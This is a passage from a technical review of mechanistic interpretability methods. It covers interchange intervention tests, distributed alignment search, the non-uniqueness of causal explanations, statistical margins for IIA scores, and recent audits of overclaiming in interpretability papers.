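As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions, presumably because this left the network less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave just one either.

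Not all of these assignments conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with backup copies may contain the same variable twice, in which case both explanations are correct. The researchers also score each variable separately, so a joint test might have eliminated some of the candidates. The finding that two different algorithms both scored perfectly in one small network is harder to dismiss, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

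They describe two ways to respond. A researcher who wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation and can accept any that works. One who wants to know what the network actually does needs stricter criteria, such as having to account for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Such a criterion would catch the backup units, for example.

### Which changes of representation are harmless

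Some explanations differ only in their coordinates. When a single subspace is swapped, the directions that span it can be chosen freely without changing the result. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (October 2026) worked out how far this freedom extends when each of several variables has its own block of coordinates.

They prove that two kinds of coordinate change, alone or combined, preserve every high-level model built on the blocks. The first transforms the coordinates within each block in any invertible way, even a nonlinear one, without mixing blocks. The second rearranges the coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to which variable. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such model.

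Their counterexample uses two binary variables, *x*1 and *x*2, with one coordinate each. Suppose a new representation stores

*y*1 = *x*1 XOR *x*2 and *y*2 = *x*2

The change loses no information, since *x*1 is *y*1 XOR *y*2. But setting *x*1 to 0 now means copying the current value of *y*2 into *y*1. That value depends on the input, so the intervention no longer fixes a coordinate at a chosen value. Reading *x*1 also requires both coordinates, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

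The AND network's hidden layer is another invertible change that mixes two variables, and a DAS rotation undoes the mixing.

The guarantee covers all high-level models on the given blocks, so a particular model may still hold after a change outside the safe class. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, a variable from one block is added to two coordinates of another. The variable cancels out because the high-level model uses only the XOR of those coordinates.

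The researchers also tried moving interventions between separately trained networks, which were small autoencoders trained on synthetic data with two known concepts. Only four of ten candidates reconstructed their inputs well enough to include. They edited a block in a reference network, translated the edit into each of these four, and compared the decoded result with the data that a real change in the concept would have produced. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for the networks' ordinary reconstructions.

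The theorem assumes that the researcher already has a correct high-level model and the right blocks, and that the match is exact, so it does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. Under those assumptions, it identifies which other representations would do equally well. Two researchers whose blocks differ only by a safe change have found the same explanation in different coordinates. If their blocks mix differently, they may have found different explanations, and both could still score 100%.

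## What each level licenses a researcher to say

A network that passes one of the four tests is sometimes guaranteed to pass another. These guarantees hold exactly only for perfect scores, which trained networks rarely reach, but they show which claims depend on which others.

### Which passes imply others

A fixed-axis pass is a special case of a learned-direction pass. A neuron's axis is a direction, so if swapping a neuron gives the predicted output every time, at least one direction in that layer passes, though a search might still miss it. Autoencoder features are an exception because a feature's strength is usually not the activation's component along the feature's direction. Swapping the feature and swapping along its direction can therefore move the activation by different amounts.

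The converse fails in the two-unit AND network, where the direction at 20 degrees passes all sixteen swaps and neither neuron does.

A perfect score on joint swaps guarantees a perfect score on single swaps, because the joint test includes them. A researcher can swap only the first variable by using the base as the source for the second, since copying the base's own value changes nothing in the network or the high-level model. A near-perfect joint score gives no such guarantee. With 1,000 inputs, only one in a thousand combinations of a base and two sources uses the base as the second source, so joint IIA could in principle be 99.9% even if all single swaps of the first variable failed. Researchers should therefore score single swaps separately. A perfect score on single swaps does not guarantee a perfect joint score either, since the network with backup copies passed all the single swaps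 but failed some joint ones.

An exact single pass also implies that the variable is decodable from the component. The argument uses a base input for which different values of the variable should produce different outputs. After a swap, the output depends on the source only through the swapped component. If every output is as predicted, sources with different values of the variable must have different components, so the component determines the value. In the AND network, (0, 1) is such a base for V1. When any source's component is copied into it, the output is "true" exactly when the source's first input is 1.

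The decoder in this argument is the rest of the network, which may be highly nonlinear. If the later layers treat a variable as true only when the component lies between 0.3 and 1.6, a linear probe on that component could fail even though every swap passes. Distinguishing all the values of a many-valued variable may also take several base inputs, and the argument doesn't apply to two values that never lead to different outputs. A variable can also be decodable without being used, as XOR is in the AND network.

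The four tests differ in two separate ways, whether the axes are fixed or learned and how many variables change at once, so they don't form a single ranking from weakest to strongest. For example, a researcher could choose two neurons in advance and replace each one's value with its value from a different source input. A pass would be very strong evidence, even though the axes are fixed.

Interchange tests insert only values from real inputs, so none of them covers every possible intervention. Lorenz and Tull call the relation these tests can establish interchange abstraction. It is weaker than constructive abstraction, which must also hold for other values. The AND network satisfies interchange abstraction but not constructive abstraction. On real inputs, the component along (0.940, 0.342) is always 0 or 1. If a researcher sets it to 1.5 in the base (0, 0), the hidden units add up to 1.923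 and the network outputs "true". The high-level model predicts "false" whether 1.5 stands for a true or a false V1, because V2 is false in this base.

### Why equal scores can differ as evidence

Moving from fixed to learned axes widens the hypothesis and adds fitted parameters, so the same IIA can be much weaker evidence.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a neuron that carries the variable passes the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the neuron carries the variable by 90. Now suppose a search over directions succeeds 95% of the time when the layer carries the variable along some direction, and 30% of the time when it doesn't, through one of the false routes described earlier. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer carries the variable along some direction by only about 3.

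A failed search, by contrast, is stronger evidence against the layer than a failed neuron swap. With the same numbers, it cuts the odds that the layer carries the variable along some direction by a factor of 14. A failed neuron swap counts heavily against the swapped neuron but not against the layer.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real network, but the control searches described earlier give some idea of the false-pass rate. Those searches use either an untrained network or an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't implement.

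### Claims and controls

The table below uses the earlier example of a language model that refuses toxic requests. The last row needs a second variable, so its high-level model refuses toxic requests unless the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) permits them.

| Test | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | "A linear probe can predict from layer 10 whether a request is toxic." | "The model uses toxicity to decide whether to refuse." | Held-out inputs; the score of a constant guess; a control for the likeliest shortcut |
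| Fixed-axis interchange | "Swapping this attention head's output changes refusals as the high-level model predicts." | "This head is the refusal mechanism." | Do-nothing baseline; pairs that separate toxicity from its correlates; fresh pairs if the researcher searched for the head |
| Learned direction | "Swapping along this direction changes refusals as predicted." | "The model normally carries toxicity along this direction." | The first two controls for fixed axes; held-out pairs; the same search on an untrained network and on an algorithm the model doesn't implement; a search inside the subspace for smaller variables |
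| Multi-variable interchange | "Toxicity and permission have separate directions, and swaps from separate sources combine as predicted." | "This is the only algorithm that describes the model." | The controls for learned directions; separate scores for single swaps; swaps that leave part of the base in place; rival algorithms |

A researcher should also report the model, the kind of input and the score with each supported claim. Neither a failed probe nor a failed swap supports the claim "the model does not use toxicity".

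### Pearl's hierarchy

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, instead orders claims by Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for one kind of claim isn't enough to support the next kind.

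In this scheme, probing provides evidence of association, because the researcher only observes the network. All three forms of interchange provide evidence about interventions. Counterfactual reasoning inspired DAS, but Joshi and colleagues classify it as interventional because it checks whether a relation holds across many pairs of inputs rather than reconstructing what would have happened in one particular case.

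The three interchange levels therefore share a rung of Pearl's hierarchy, which ranks kinds of question. "What happens if I swap this?" is the same kind of question for a neuron as for a learned direction. Joshi and colleagues describe the remaining difference between these levels in terms of identifiability, which concerns how many rival explanations fit the same evidence. They point out that finding one set of components whose replacement changes the behaviour does not show that it is the only such set, or that the behaviour depends on it.

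Joshi and colleagues are doubtful about counterfactual claims, which they say "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". To answer this with Pearl's procedure, a researcher infers the unobserved factors behind the original run, changes the activation, and predicts the output with those factors held fixed. They say patching carries out only the second step.

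For a single run of a network, this objection seems too strong. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the input as the only outside factor, since the network's computation contains no other randomness. Rerunning the same prompt with the new activation therefore shows directly what the network would have done. (If the model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the random numbers.) The rerun does not settle a counterfactual about a high-level variable, such as "if the model had judged this request harmless, it would have complied". That claim also requires the swapped part to be the model's judgement of the request.

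Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their methods support. Of 185 scorable claims from 50 papers, 53.5% used wording that allows a stronger reading than the method justifies. Typically, the paper described an interchange result with a word such as "encodes" or "performs", or as "the circuit".

The percentage is rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with human oversight, and it produced a figure of 41.9% when run from a fixed prompt. The paper also applies its standard inconsistently. Its annotation rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for researchers treats it as a claim of association. The checklist also lists interchange as counterfactual evidence, which contradicts the rest of the paper. If specialists in causal language can't use these words consistently, a paper that says "encodes"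 should define it.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state what has to be true for their results to support their conclusions. These conditions are called identification assumptions in causal inference. For interchange, one is that the swap doesn't work through a normally dormant route. For DAS, another is that the search finds real alignments and not artifacts of the optimisation. IIA can be high even if either assumption is false.

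Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so that count adds little evidence about the main texts. In the same audit, between 19 and 26 papers presented a score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

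At least one of the audit's codings looks too harsh. The audit records no falsifiability test for the study that applied DAS to Alpaca, but that study included a random-weights control, which directly helps show whether the search produces artifacts.

Lin and Liu list it as an assumption of causal abstraction that the correspondence between the network and the high-level model holds under interventions. Interchange tests measure something close to this, so calling it an assumption makes the argument look more circular than it is.

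Lin and Liu's main proposal is still sensible. A paper that makes a causal claim should say so in its abstract, name the strategy behind it and number its assumptions. For each core assumption, it should offer a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumption fails. For example, a DAS study might state that it assumes its search finds only directions the model uses. If the same search scored nearly as well on an untrained network, the study would claim only control over the output. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and ask reviewers to watch for that.

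### How precise an IIA is

An IIA computed on every possible pair, such as 15 out of 16 in the AND network, has no sampling error. On a large model the researcher tests a sample. If *n* independent pairs give an IIA of *p*, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 90% on 200 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

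Pairs that share inputs are not independent, so the true margin can be much wider than one calculated as if they were. Suppose an alignment fails completely on 5% of inputs, whether they serve as base or source, and works on all others. The true IIA is 0.95², or about 90%. A researcher who draws 15 inputs and tests every ordered pair of different inputs has 210 pairs, which would give a margin of about 4 points if the pairs were independent. But the sample has a 46% chance of containing no failing inputs, which gives an IIA of 100%, and a 37% chance of containing one, which gives 87%. With two failing inputs, the IIA is 74%. Drawing new inputs for every pair avoids this problem. If that isn't practical, repeatedly resampling the inputs, rather than the pairs, gives a more accurate margin.

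The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance. People often check the score after 100 pairs, then after 500, and stop when it seems good enough. Each check is another chance to get a good score by luck. Asiaee (July 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new pair, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

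The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. If the total error probability is δ, the interval after *n* pairs uses

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The δₙ sum to δ over all *n*. After 200 pairs, with δ = 0.05, the margin is about 19 points. Applying the same inequality once, at a fixed sample size, gives about 10 points. Both margins are wider than the 4 points above because the inequality does not account for how little the scores vary when nearly every swap succeeds.

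A second version does use it, through imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the true score, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every result at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher therefore discards any value for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The abstractions were smaller networks that kept some of the units in one hidden layer and had no variables a person would recognise. The best one kept 256 of 512 units. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, it agreed with the original network 99.0% of the time. The betting method took 64 tests to establish that agreement was at least 90%, and the simple method took 1,141.

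When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, agreement between the same two networks fell to 68.9%. An IIA therefore depends on the choice of swaps as well as on the network and the alignment, and neither number is more correct.

The method also lets a researcher sample likely failures more often, as long as they get correspondingly less weight in the average. A researcher who tests *K* sites and reports the best can still use the method by dividing the error probability by *K*, which widens each interval. But Asiaee notes that the method solves only the problem of estimating a score. It would give an equally narrow interval around the IIA of a direction that the network never uses.

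A confidence interval also doesn't cover the researcher's other choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these can matter for circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that supposedly explain a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. It varied seven choices, such as the evaluation metric and the replacement for a removed component, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The study then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour comes from and how many components it involves.

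Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, followed by one that placed it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when the circuits were the same size and the statements were only about layers. Mahale tested one model and one task, and did not measure IIA. But a DAS study involves similar choices, including the site, the number of directions and the distribution of input pairs, so reporting results for several reasonable settings would be useful there too.

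### Finding where an alignment works

An IIA of 90% could mean that every swap has a one-in-ten chance of failing, or that the alignment is perfect on most inputs and useless on a few. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, have a procedure for telling these apart. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the alignment.
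2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Test pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if every swap between them gives the predicted output. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

In the 2020 study of BERT, researchers also looked for groups of inputs on which every swap works. The classifier is a useful addition because it lets researchers check whether the pattern holds for inputs that weren't used to find it.

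Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C each depend on whether two tokens are equal. They used DAS to look for the final answer and found a site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The procedure found a group made up mostly of inputs for which "A and B" is false. For these inputs the answer equals C, which suggests that the site holds C rather than the final answer.

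The score supports the diagnosis that the site probably holds a good copy of C rather than a noisy copy of the answer. If the site holds only C, a swap fails when the source's C is false and "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, this happens for 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of pairs. The expected IIA is then 81%, close to the observed value.

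Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable. Using DAS, they located it almost perfectly at another position in the same layer, and they isolated A by repeating the procedure at an earlier site. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

Another experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesised variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. When Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation at the last token, at layer 15, only 24% of the possible links between inputs existed, mostly among questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier based on position alone selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one based on autoencoder features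 reached 98%. A researcher could say that swapping this activation transfers the position for statements near the start or end of the list. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand.

The third experiment shows that such groups can also be misleading. It tested directions that multi-task DAS had learned for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, and their IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. The procedure found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of around 98% within each. Li and colleagues describe the directions as faithful within these languages but not between them. But copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should not change any answer, so a swap with no effect would score just as high. The group of logic-task inputs for which "A and B" is true has the same weakness, since the answer is true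 for all of them.
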